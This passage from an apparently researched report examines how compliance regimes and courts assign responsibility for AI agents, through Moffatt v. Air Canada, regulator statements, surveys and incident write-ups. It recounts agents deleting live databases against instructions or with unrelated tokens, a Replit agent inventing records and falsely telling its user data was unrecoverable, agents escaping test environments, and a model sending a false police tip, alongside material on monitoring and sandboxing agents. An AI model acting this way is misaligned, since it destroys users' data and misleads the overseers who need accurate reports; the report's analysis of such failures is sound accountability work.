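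Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

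Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Rivers refused to treat the chatbot as separate from the airline, but held Air Canada liable on a narrower ground, negligent misrepresentation, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defense. Under a strict attribution rule, the chatbot's answer would count as the airline's own, however much care the airline had taken.

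The Civil Resolution Tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, because a customer had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another. The billing company would be in a similar position if its agent told a hospital that a bill was paid while the correct balance was on another screen.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers inferred that evidence of the fare would not have helped the airline, and accepted the figure Moffatt had been quoted. A tribunal might draw the same inference about what an AI agent did if the company had deleted the agent's logs.

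*Moffatt* is a small-claims ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, so the tribunal didn't need to consider how much authority a company gives to software that can act. If the chatbot had issued the refund itself, Air Canada might have disputed whether it had authorized the chatbot to do so.

### Official warnings about AI agents, but no penalties found

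No published order or judgment under Sarbanes-Oxley, HIPAA, PCI DSS or the trading rules appears to depend on an AI agent's action. This finding is tentative. No case title in HHS's *Resolution Agreements* list, which runs to August 18, 2025, mentions an AI agent, and one search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no later case. The search did not cover court dockets, SEC and FINRA records, or HHS cases after August 2025.

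Even a complete search might find nothing, because such cases can take years. The SEC took 14 months to settle with Knight. More than six years passed between the BayCare patient's complaint and the signed agreement. At BayCare's pace, a 2026 complaint about an agent that opened the wrong files might not produce a settlement until the early 2030s.

The nearest thing to enforcement is outside these regimes. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the European Commission is preparing its first formal cases under the EU's AI Act, against those two companies. Over the summer, agents from both companies had escaped their test environments and reached outside organizations. The Commission could open proceedings in December or January, and a company found in breach could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover,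 whichever is higher. These cases would concern the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, so they would settle little about the responsibility of a company that rents a model to fix its billing program.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when their AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). The ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. But Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these are inquiries and that the ICO has found nobody in breach. The ICO has also asked for evidence on agents to help it write guidance and a statutory code, which suggests that it doesn't expect the existing rules to cover every case.

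The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has taken a similar position. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, agrees that consumer-protection liability extends to what a company's agents do, but doubts that criminal hacking laws reach as far. One likely obstacle is that prosecutors generally have to prove intent, which is hard to do if an agent chose its own target. A company could then owe money for an intrusion even though no person had committed a crime.

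Ferguson has been more cautious about companies that supply AI tools. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recalls, the objection was that the agency was punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose product. The two positions are compatible because one concerns a company's own agent and the other concerns a product that other people use. If the FTC followed both, it would probably pursue the billing company for a deceptive bill its agent sent to a patient, and would need evidence of the AI vendor's own wrongdoing before pursuing the vendor.

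## Incident reports: agents that changed or deleted live systems

AI agents have deleted live databases and caused at least one long outage, though regulators may not yet have penalized a company for an agent's action. Public accounts of these incidents come mostly from the people who lost the data, the companies that supplied the agents, and journalists with sources inside those companies. This evidence is weaker than the evidence behind the SEC's order against Knight Capital, which came from an official investigation.

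### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any change to the live system. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission.

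Nobody had approved the deletion, and Lemkin had expressly forbidden it. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still reach the database. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and kept its data there. One agent could therefore write a change and apply it to live data. It is less clear whose login the agent used, since the agent, app and database all ran on the same platform.

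Lemkin published his chat with the agent, which became the main public record of the incident. According to Tom's Hardware, when he pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and had run database commands without permission. An auditor could not rely much on this apparent confession, because the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, including for databases, and suggests that Lemkin was too ready to believe the agent.

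The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the agent had also invented about 4,000 user accounts. Invented records in a company's ledger could do more harm than a deletion, because staff quickly notice a missing table but may not notice false entries.

Lemkin blamed Replit, and Replit largely accepted the blame. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, gave Lemkin a refund and said the deletion "should never be possible". A spokesperson attributed the deletion to the model's hallucinations. Masad promised to block the agent's access to live systems, so that protecting them would no longer depend on the agent following Lemkin's instruction.

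### Amazon: an agent with its operator's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service in parts of mainland China was disrupted for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, relying on four people familiar with the matter. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes. So outsiders can't check what the logs recorded or whose name was on the entries.

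Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, explains that Kiro normally needs two humans to sign off before it pushes a change. In this case the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error, so it could release a change alone if the operator could. The engineers had let the agent make changes, but nothing in the press accounts suggests that anyone approved a deletion.

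Amazon denied that its AI was at fault. A spokesperson told CRN that the cause was "misconfigured access controls" (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" (Financial Times, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It stressed that the outage was small and said that a second incident involving its AI tools had not affected any customer-facing AWS service.

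Employees, however, told the newspaper that the company generally treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator. The federal security catalogue rests on the same assumption about programs acting for a user.

AWS later introduced mandatory reviews and staff training, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*. Training might help an engineer set narrower permissions. A mandatory review does more, because a second person checks the agent's plan before it reaches the live system, whatever permissions the agent has.

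### PocketOS: a token made for another job

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. The agent came from the software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane.

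The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a login problem. By Crane's account, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens were not limited to particular jobs, so this one could also delete live data. Railway's interface required no confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too.

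The agent used a token that PocketOS had issued, not Crane's own login, and Railway's system accepted the token as valid. Nobody had asked for the deletion. A reviewer at Railway could not have known from the token alone that an agent was using it for a job its owner never intended.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment system kept billing some newer clients who were missing from the restored database, which an auditor would recognize as an accounting problem as well as a technical one.

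VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later said it had recovered the data. Crane had published his post before that, while he was still waiting for an answer.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and that it had broken its rule against destructive actions nobody requested. Crane treats this reply as evidence from the agent "on the record", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. The reply is plausible and fits the rest of the story, but a log of the commands would be better evidence of what happened. Neither the reply nor a log would necessarily show why the agent deleted the volume.

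Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed and Railway for the design of its tokens and backups. He wants vendors to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, limit each token to its purpose and store backups elsewhere. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how many readers blamed Crane instead. Crane's complaint about the tokens is persuasive, since he says Railway gave no warning of what they could do. His complaint about the backups is weaker, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and PocketOS had no recent copy anywhere else.

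### More deletions in the autumn of 2026

In September, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to modify only a test copy of a project. The agent deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). It had misread where the test copy ended, because a Windows feature can make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season.

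The incident in Cross's headline is the smallest but perhaps the most instructive. On November 4, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. PocketOS also had backups, but the token used to delete its data could be used to delete the backups.

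### "User error" or "AI error"?

Amazon's explanation and the press reports are compatible. The agent chose to delete the environment, and the operator's permissions allowed it. The outage required both, so calling it "user error" or "AI error" names only one of two causes. Unlike Amazon's explanation, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the tool's autonomous actions as central.

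Amazon is right that another tool with those permissions, such as a script, could also have deleted the environment. But someone would have had to write the deletion into the script or run the wrong one. With Kiro, an engineer could start the work without deciding to delete anything. Amazon's argument therefore explains why so much damage was possible, but it doesn't explain why the environment was deleted.

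It is also unclear who the "user" is. An engineer with broader permissions than expected may not have set them or known how broad they were. Companies decide who can grant access and how often someone reviews it, so under the regimes in earlier sections, misconfigured access is primarily the company's failure. The SEC likewise charged Knight, not the technician who missed a server.

Each party also had reasons to prefer its own explanation. Amazon sells Kiro, so a finding against the agent would hurt its product. Crane had angry customers and had already contacted a lawyer. Replit also had a product to protect, but still said that the deletion should have been impossible.

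The cause each company named seems to have affected its remedy less than one might expect. Replit blamed the model's hallucinations and promised to separate the agent from live data. Amazon blamed access settings and added reviews. Both chose controls that would also help against a careless employee, rather than relying only on persuading the agent to behave better. An auditor could test either remedy without deciding what was to blame.

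### Anthropic: 72 days before anyone noticed

A company may also fail to notice for months that its agent has done anything wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) discloses that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

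In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and that the police learned of the discovery on October 7. Anthropic's report gives the latter date as October 8, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

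No human had approved the tip, but Anthropic's instructions hadn't forbidden it. They barred the model from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Replit's failure was different because its agent broke a relevant rule that the user had stated. A list of forbidden actions will probably always omit something, so a company is safer with a short list of permitted ones.

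The public form required no login, and the model left the name and contact fields empty. The police could later find the entry in the site's records, marked as spam, but they didn't know an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Only Anthropic had the records to trace it. Compliance regimes generally give an auditor access to the records of the company under review. They do much less for an outsider who receives a false message and doesn't know which company to ask.

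Anthropic took responsibility for the model's actions. It notified each agency and briefed the White House, and it didn't suggest that the model was at fault. The police still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. It is also changing how it trains its models. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organization that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification.

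An earlier incident, from January, took even longer to find. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some records. Staff found these in August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and discovered the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases of similar severity.

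Anthropic had recorded the January incident but hadn't examined the record. HIPAA requires companies to do both, and examining the records is much harder at this scale. Staff found the missing records because they were preparing the material for an outsider. Using Claude to review Claude's actions is probably the only practical way to get through 9.2 million records, but the reviewer may overlook the same things as the model it checks.

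### What an auditor might have found

No auditor or regulator appears to have ruled on these incidents under Sarbanes-Oxley, HIPAA or PCI DSS. The table applies the rules as if each incident had happened to a system that one of these regimes covers. The results are inferences from the rule texts, not findings against the companies.

| Incident | Suppose the system had held | Probable breach or deficiency |
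|---|---|---|
| Replit | Card data | PCI DSS 6.5.1 and 6.5.4: nobody approved the change, and one agent could build and release it |
| Amazon | A listed company's ledger | A change-control deficiency under AS 2201: the required second approval didn't happen |
| PocketOS | Card data | PCI DSS 7.2.5: the token allowed far more than its job required |
| PocketOS | Patient records | HIPAA's duty to keep retrievable copies of patient data |
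| Anthropic | Patient records sent to an outside website | HIPAA's duty to review activity records regularly |

The PocketOS matches are the best supported, because Crane describes the token and the backups in detail. If Railway offered no token with narrower permissions, PocketOS could not have fixed the problem in its own settings. But under PCI DSS a company remains responsible for work it outsources, so PocketOS would have needed another safeguard or another host.

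The Amazon incident is a less certain match. An outage that everyone notices is unlikely to indicate a material weakness, but the same permissions might also let an agent alter figures unnoticed.

In the Anthropic example, HIPAA would also set a deadline for reporting a breach. A business associate has at most 60 days to tell the hospital or insurer, counted from when it discovered the breach or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Anthropic told the police within about ten days of finding the tip, which would have been well within that limit. But if a diligent review would have found the tip in July, the deadline would have passed before September 28.

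### Two outages out of how many changes?

None of these reports shows how often agents damage live systems. Amazon may be right that mistakes are no more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check without knowing how many changes the tools made. Suppose engineers working by hand cause one outage in every 10,000 changes, and the press reports two outages caused by Amazon's agents. The agents' outage rate would be a tenth of the engineers' if the agents had made 200,000 changes, but ten times the engineers' if they had made only 2,000.

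*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a survey report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code. That figure is the share of organizations affected, not the rate of outages per change. AI code also includes code that an employee checked and released, so the figure doesn't measure what agents do when they act alone.

The number of news stories is misleading too, because several articles may rest on one person's account. Most coverage of the Amazon outage goes back to the Financial Times and its four sources, and the news report on PocketOS in the AI Incident Database relies heavily on Crane's post.

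The incidents that become public are also unusual. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and Lemkin and Crane both wrote about their losses online. If an agent records revenue in the wrong year, as at the billing company, customers see no outage and the company has little reason to publicize the mistake. Sarbanes-Oxley, which emphasizes approvals more than the other regimes do, exists largely to catch errors like this that outsiders don't see, so it is probably the regime we can learn least about from public incidents.

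The failures of Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's rules show that written instructions can fail to restrain an agent. They don't show how often this happens, because cases where an agent obeys its instructions don't make the news. The reports also can't establish that a human approver would have prevented the damage. At Amazon, a second engineer would probably have stopped a plan to delete a live environment if the deletion was clear from the plan and the engineer read it, but the public accounts don't give enough detail to judge whether either condition would have been met.

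The evidence on recovery is better because the incidents tested it. Lemkin's rollback worked, and so did Baude's version history. PocketOS's own backups failed, and the company lost a weekend of normal business before Railway recovered the data. A company can test its own recovery by checking whether any login its agent can use, or any token the agent can find, can delete the backups.

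## Surveys and field observation: how firms identify and supervise agents

PocketOS didn't know what its token could do, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had contacted the police. Public incidents can't show how many other companies know as little about their agents. Surveys give a better indication, but most were funded by identity software vendors, which benefit from alarming results.

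Two of the most detailed surveys come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. In September and October 2025, the alliance questioned 285 IT and security professionals online (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Strata Identity, which sells software for managing logins across several clouds, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on the alliance's January 2026 survey of another 228 professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, sponsored that survey and also helped write the questions. The figures in both surveys come from respondents' descriptions of their own employers, not inspections.

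### Few live inventories, many borrowed logins

In the Strata survey, 21% of organizations kept a real-time list of their agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Another 32% had records that lagged behind, 32% planned to build a list within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Based on this result, Strata warns on its website that nearly 80% of organizations deploying autonomous AI can't tell in real time what it is doing. But a reliable weekly list would be enough for an auditor who wants to know which agents could reach the ledger in October, and up to 53% of the organizations might have had records at least that good. Some of the rest may have had little to list, since only 40% had agents in production, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

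A list also omits any agents the company hasn't found. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 418 people in January 2026, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents. Token Security, which sells identity protection for agents, funded the survey. Respondents can report an unknown agent only once somebody has found or suspected it, so the figure probably measures how often companies have been surprised. Old agents are also a risk because they can keep their credentials while dormant, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. Memorial Healthcare's leftover account similarly kept working for a year.

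Baron's respondents also described how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts. They could choose several answers:

| How the agent appears | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The table shows that shared accounts and delegated access are common, and many companies evidently use several arrangements at once. It doesn't show exactly how many companies can tell their agents apart, because an application identity may belong to one agent or to a program that runs several.

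The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes a survey in which every organization used some persistent credentials for its agents, and only 45% used any short-lived ones. Strata's website states that 44% of organizations use static API keys, which are passwords for programs, but the alliance's own announcement says that 44% "use or plan to use" them. Pogorelec's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) reports that four in ten companies haven't yet worked out how agents should log in to their programming interfaces.

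### Can a quarter of companies trace an action, or three quarters?

The share of companies that can trace what an agent did depends heavily on how strictly one reads the answers.

| Ability, and survey | Strict reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trace an action to a human or system (Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata) | 28%, in all environments | 74%, in all or some |
| Trace an action to its context or initiator (Baron, for Aembit) | 25% agree strongly | 69% agree strongly or somewhat |

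The strict reading is closer to what an auditor needs. An auditor who picks an action to trace won't accept that the company can trace actions in most of its systems but not in the one where that action happened. On the strict reading, the two surveys agree fairly well, at about a quarter of companies.

Even those companies might not be able to find an accountable person, because both questions allow an action to be traced to something other than a human, such as the program that started the agent. Strata's website presents the 28% as companies that can trace actions to "a human sponsor", which is a stricter test than the alliance describes.

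Baron's summary contains a similar leap in reporting that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. In the underlying result, 32% said they could do so "very clearly", so the 68% includes anyone who gave a less emphatic answer.

### The name in the log and the team that gets blamed

Baron also asked which team takes responsibility when an agent does something unintended. Security or IT was the most common answer, at 28%, followed by development or engineering at 25% and business or product owners at 18%. Another 9% said teams share responsibility, and 15% were unsure. Only 6% assign it to the human who started the agent.

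That last figure is striking next to the 31% of organizations that let agents work under a human's identity. In many of them, the log would name an engineer whom the company doesn't consider responsible. That may be fair, since the engineer may not have chosen the agent's permissions, but the company then needs another record to connect the login with whoever is responsible. Naming a team isn't enough for COSO, which wants a named owner for each AI tool, or for the card industry's council, which wants one individual.

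The largest poll, with more than 3,400 responses, comes from ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. It had no vendor backing, though ISACA does sell courses and credentials in AI auditing. Asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents chose the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while one in five didn't know.

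"Don't know" answers are hard to interpret because the company may have a good rule that the respondent has never read. But these respondents work in audit, security and governance, and a rule they don't know about won't help much in an emergency. Fifty-six percent also didn't know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident. By comparison, a European trading firm must be able to cancel all its orders at once.

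Only 36% of ISACA's respondents said that humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand. The poll covers AI systems in general, including some that only produce text, so the low figure doesn't necessarily indicate a failure of change control. An auditor would want a separate figure for changes to live systems.

Surveys also disagree about whether companies are ready for an audit. In the Strata survey, 84% of organizations doubted that they could pass one focused on agents' behavior or access. By contrast, *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by Schellman, a compliance auditor, in which 74% of 525 US professionals believed they could pass an AI audit. Companies may have improved between the surveys, but it is also easier to be optimistic about AI governance in general than about agents' access. The article's headline puts the share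 that are actually ready at 27%, but that figure also comes from a survey, so it presumably reflects stricter scoring of people's answers, not 525 audits.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

An inspection can find things that nobody at the company would think to report. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the security of nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company. Maiti is a security executive at Commure, which makes software for hospitals, and also founded the security company nFactor. The assessment therefore covers work closely connected to Maiti's own, but it is unusually detailed about the security problems.

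The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each had its own virtual machine and a human owner, and could run commands, edit files and rewrite its own instructions. In a survey, the company could reasonably have claimed separate agents with named owners. On March 11, 2026, a scan of all nine machines found four serious problems:

- One agent's startup file contained 12 API keys, including one for the company's code and one for its AI model.
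- On the same machine, any user or program could read the file that held all the agent's stored credentials.
- A second agent's credentials file was just as exposed.
- A third agent had a key for the AI model in its startup file.

The company fixed all four that day by deleting the keys from the startup files and restricting who could read the others. It left several medium-severity problems unfixed, mostly credentials scattered in working folders. Maiti doesn't say whether the company replaced the exposed keys. If it didn't, anyone who had already copied them could still use them, though Maiti reports no sign that anyone had.

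The scanner, Tony, was itself an AI agent with access to all nine machines. Tony both finds problems and repairs them, so a mistake in its repairs might go unnoticed. Maiti therefore suggests splitting the two jobs in future. Google's cloud records Tony's administrative actions in logs that Tony can't change or delete, which gives the company a better audit trail than most agents leave. But Tony can also configure audit logging, so an auditor should check which other logs it can switch off.

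Maiti's proposed design has four layers. A sandbox separates each agent from the machine it runs on. A companion program holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests before forwarding them, so the agent never sees a key. Network rules let each agent contact only listed addresses. Labels in the prompt mark which text comes from a verified sender and which is untrusted. Maiti calls this last layer the most brittle, because it depends on the model obeying instructions. The companion program is probably the most useful idea, because PocketOS's agent misused a stray key, and an agent that can't read any keys couldn't do that.

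The paper is less convincing as evidence that the design works. Its abstract describes the architecture as deployed and reports results from 90 days, but the full four-layer version was still a "migration target", and the dated steps cover about five weeks, from February 3 to March 11. Maiti also counts nine of eleven attack patterns from an earlier study by Shapira and colleagues as covered, but matched defenses to them on paper instead of repeating the attacks. Maiti's study can show what one company found, but not how often other companies would find the same or how many attacks the new design would stop.

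Maiti matches each type of weakness to a provision of HIPAA's Security Rule. Some of the matches are closer than others.

| Weakness | Provision Maiti cites | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Access control, 164.312(a) | Well, since a stray key can admit a program the company never approved |
| Misuse of the agent's power to run commands | Access control and access management, 164.312(a) and 164.308(a)(4) | Well |
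| Data sent to outside addresses | Transmission security, 164.312(e) | Partly, since the rule protects data on its way and the problem here is the recipient |
| Hidden instructions and false identities | Access control and security training, 164.312(a) and 164.308(a)(5) | Poorly for training, which covers the workforce |
| Unrestricted database queries | Audit controls, 164.312(b) | Partly, since a log records a query but doesn't limit it |
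| Settings that differ between machines | Periodic evaluation, 164.308(a)(8) | Well |

The mapping leaves out the Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard, which would apply most directly to an agent with unrestricted access to a patient database. It also does little for attribution, because a company could adopt all four layers and still not record which person had asked an agent to open a file.

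### What users do when an agent asks permission

Companies that make agents can observe directly how users supervise them, because their software records each request and the user's answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user would approve 99. The contrast with plans is suggestive, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A single command within a plan they've accepted gives them less to object to. Measuring attention requires a test with requests known to be dangerous, and Anthropic has run one.

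As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking for permission. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which in practice allows nearly anything, because a Python script can rename a file or delete a database. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off.

Experienced users rely on approval even less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

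That may be a sensible way to work, but it would give the billing company's auditor little to rely on. The engineer who interrupts the agent also started it, so duties are not separated. There is also no record that she approved the steps she let pass. And an interruption would have come too late to save PocketOS's data, which was gone in nine seconds.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The 73% isn't directly comparable to ISACA's 36%, because ISACA counted respondents who reported human approval beforehand, while Anthropic counted actions with any sign of human involvement. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see what checks its customers had added in their own systems.

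In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default for most individual and team plans. A classifier examines each action, allows those it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These rates cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. A model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who use the automated check. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

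### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers' own reports are partly consistent with these records. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed requests, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said.

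Developers' actual settings are probably looser than some of the limits they state. In the same survey, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent full administrator rights, and 23.4% said they would never let it delete anything. A developer can sincerely oppose deletions and still have written a rule that allows any Python command, including one that deletes data. Because surveys record what people intend to allow, an auditor has to check the settings to learn which actions are permitted.

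Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers separately about the code an agent writes and the actions it takes along the way. They recruited volunteers through social media and a paid research panel, and discarded about two thirds of the submissions, many because people had finished too quickly. The sample therefore doesn't represent developers in general, but no vendor helped write the questions.

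Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Change control mostly concerns the finished code, so a company can review every line of a billing change without examining the command that the agent ran against the live database while writing it. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so the command might leave little trace.

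Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely than others to approve agents' actions without close review (70% against 43%). The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much each person used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported looser approval for six of the seven types of action. However, those who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review: access to secrets, access to personal data, changes to live configurations, and destructive commands.

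How much freedom an agent gets depends more on the developer than on the job. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest is unexplained, and some of it may come from developers treating particular tasks differently. This is a problem for any compliance regime, because a control is supposed to be strict where the risk is high, whichever developer is using the agent. The billing company can correct this by setting permissions centrally, so that engineers can't relax them on their own laptops.

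### Was access any tidier before agents?

Organizations were losing track of logins long before they had agents, as New Haven and Memorial Healthcare show. In Baron's survey, 74% of organizations agreed that agents often get more access than they need. Many might have said the same of their employees, but Baron gives no comparable figure, so the survey can't show whether agents have made access control worse.

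The natural baseline is the material weaknesses that listed companies disclose in their annual reports. A count of those caused by poor separation of duties or excessive system access, from the years before agents, would show how often companies failed at the same controls with human staff. That rate couldn't be compared directly with Baron's 74%, because a weakness is material only if it threatens the accuracy of the accounts, and an employee with too much access often doesn't.

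A company can make a fairer comparison with its own records. It could take 50 employee accounts and 50 agent accounts on the same system, check each permission against the work the account does, and count the permissions nobody can justify. If the agent accounts have no more of these than the employee accounts, the company's access problem predates the agents, and it should fix the problem for both.

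## Experiments: do human approval and a second reviewer work?

An agent with exactly the access it needs can still make a faulty change, and compliance regimes rely on reviewers to stop such changes. The regimes assume that a human approver catches errors and that a second reviewer doesn't miss the same errors as the first.

An example with invented percentages shows how much depends on the second assumption. Suppose 5% of the changes that the billing company's coding agent makes are faulty. If the reviewing agent errs independently and misses 20% of the faulty changes, 1% of all changes go live with a fault (0.05 × 0.20). If the two agents share a model, as KPMG warned they might, and the reviewing agent therefore misses 60%, the share rises to 3%. Over 2,000 changes a year, 60 faulty changes would go live instead of 20. Experiments give some idea of which percentages are realistic.

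### Confident approval of faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a defect that passed the checks in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

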